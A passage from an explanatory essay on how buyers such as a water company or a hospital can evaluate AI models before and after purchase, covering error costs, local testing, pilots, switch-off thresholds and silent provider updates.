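The price of error is hard to estimate, though. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply the average cost of a malpractice suit, about $500,000, by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to one. They get $333, although they also describe their estimate as about $1,000. Either figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital should treat it as a minimum. A buyer can repeat the calculation with several prices and see whether the choice changes. The water company should buy Basic if the price of error is anywhere below 7.50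 euros, so it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 4 or 6.

### Local cases, then real users

A buyer can test models on its own cases, which replaces most of the assumptions about the benchmark with direct evidence. The water company could draw 300 emails at random from the past year and have two employees independently record the right department for each before they see any model's answer. It should also check where staff originally sent these emails, to get a human error rate to compare with the models'.

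Poorly designed local tests can be as misleading as public benchmarks. Employees may choose emails that are memorable or that they consider difficult, instead of typical ones. NIST found that, for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Small tests are also easy to overinterpret. A model that forwards 20 out of 20 emails correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 14%.

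Raman and colleagues propose an order for such tests, which they call staged evaluation. A practitioner first compares the benchmark's documentation with the planned use. The practitioner then tests the task assumptions by collecting real conversations and measuring how much worse the model does on them. Once these drops in performance are small enough, the practitioner ranks the outcome assumptions by importance, looks for existing research on them, and tests the important ones that remain. This last stage may require an experiment on how people behave or a randomised trial.

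The order of the stages makes sense, because there is little point in running a trial with patients if the model already fails on their messages. If people don't follow correct advice, a hospital can change the setup, for instance by adding reminders. But practitioners decide for themselves when a drop is small enough, so an enthusiastic buyer could easily accept a large one. Raman and colleagues applied the stages to the medical chatbot trial in retrospect, and didn't observe a buyer using them.

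Raman and colleagues argue that these checks need not cost too much, because testing task assumptions requires only a few samples from the place of use and a buyer pays most of the cost at the start. A few samples can reveal a large problem, such as patients who leave out half their symptoms, but they will often miss a moderate difference between the benchmark and real use, so they can't show that the two are alike. The argument is also less convincing for outcome assumptions, because trials with real users are expensive.

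The water company could run a fairly cheap pilot in which software randomly assigns half the incoming emails to the model and half to staff for a month. The company would record how long each email took to reach the right department and how much time staff spent correcting mistakes. It shouldn't rely on asking staff whether they like the system, since the health workers in Kano liked the advice they received even though it didn't help them target tests better.

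The pilot might also show that the company had misjudged the cost of a mistake, which a test on stored emails could not reveal. Employees who trust the model might take longer to notice a misdirected email, so that each mistake costs 10 euros instead of 5. Avoiding 200 mistakes would then save 2,000 euros a month, and Plus would be worth the extra 1,500 after all.

### When to stop

The company should decide before the launch what would make it switch the system off, because it will be harder to agree on a limit once people depend on the system. Suppose it buys Basic, expects 18% of emails to go to the wrong department, and checks 100 random emails a week. It could pause the system whenever 27 or more are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 18%, this would happen by chance slightly less than once a year on average. If the rate rose to 30%, the company would have a 78% chance of noticing in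 the first week.

A system can get worse even if the buyer's emails stay the same, because suppliers update their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes that users might not have known about, across 29 model services from seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open models, which anyone can download and which buyers might expect to stay the same. The researchers detected the changes from shifts in the probabilities that models assigned to words, so some may have made no difference to users. Two providers declined to give details when the researchers asked about the changes.

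Some model updates break the software that relies on them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A model can fail such a test by adding explanations around good code, but this would still have caused a problem for a company whose software was built to receive only code. The paper proposes "compatibility gates", which automatically run a set of tests on each update and, if any test fails, block the update until someone has reviewed the failure. The water company could reuse its 300 emails for these tests, as long as it keeps them private.

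A gate works only if the buyer can keep using the old version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model developers that sell access over the internet. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how customers could stay on a fixed one. Customers who use a general model name may get a new model without asking for it. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times.

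None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer is the one in the published evaluations. Even if the version is fixed, a provider can change the safety filters or hidden instructions around it. Buyers should therefore ask for a fixed version and for notice of other changes, and keep up their weekly checks whether or not they get these. They should also read the terms of service before testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage independent tests.

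### Buyers with little time or money

Many organisations don't do this much testing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed 2024 survey responses from 2,174 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, such as tools that estimate a patient's risk of readmission, 65.6% had checked the accuracy of most or all of them on their own patients. Only 46.7% had also checked most or all of them for bias and monitored them after launch, and 32.6% had done none of the three for most of their models. The hospitals reported this themselves, so testing may be less common than these figures suggest.

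Hospitals with the fewest resources may also be the least able to find out that a product doesn't suit them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains why large financial institutions also find it hard to run internal benchmarks on every new model. Each supplier has to pass security and legal checks before staff can run its model on internal data, and developers release new models faster than staff can test them. Good test questions take expertise to write and go out of date when products or regulations change. These are good reasons to use public scores for the shortlist, but they apply much less strongly to testing two or three finalists.

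Buyers can also reduce the work by testing only what could change the decision. To measure the gap between Basic and Plus to within 1 point, the water company would need about 5,400 emails, assuming the middle row of the table applies. At two minutes each, recording the right department for all of them would take about 180 hours. But when both models choose the same department, they are both right or both wrong, so the email doesn't affect the gap. Staff would need to check only the emails on which the models disagree, perhaps 800, which would take about 27 hours. They would still need to check a random sample to find out how often the chosen model is wrong.

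Several water companies could share a test and each add a few dozen emails of their own. Raman and colleagues suggest a similar public database of medical trials, which would show which assumptions have held and where. A small clinic could look up whether patients follow a chatbot's advice instead of running its own trial, though it would have to judge whether the patients in those trials were like its own.

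For a low-risk purchase, even a local test may be unnecessary. If a mistake costs a few cents and the contract runs month to month, the water company could start with the cheaper model and check a sample of its work each week. A hospital can't treat a symptom checker this way, because the first mistake it discovers might have kept a patient with a brain haemorrhage at home. If the hospital can't afford a proper test and no similar hospital has published one, it should wait.
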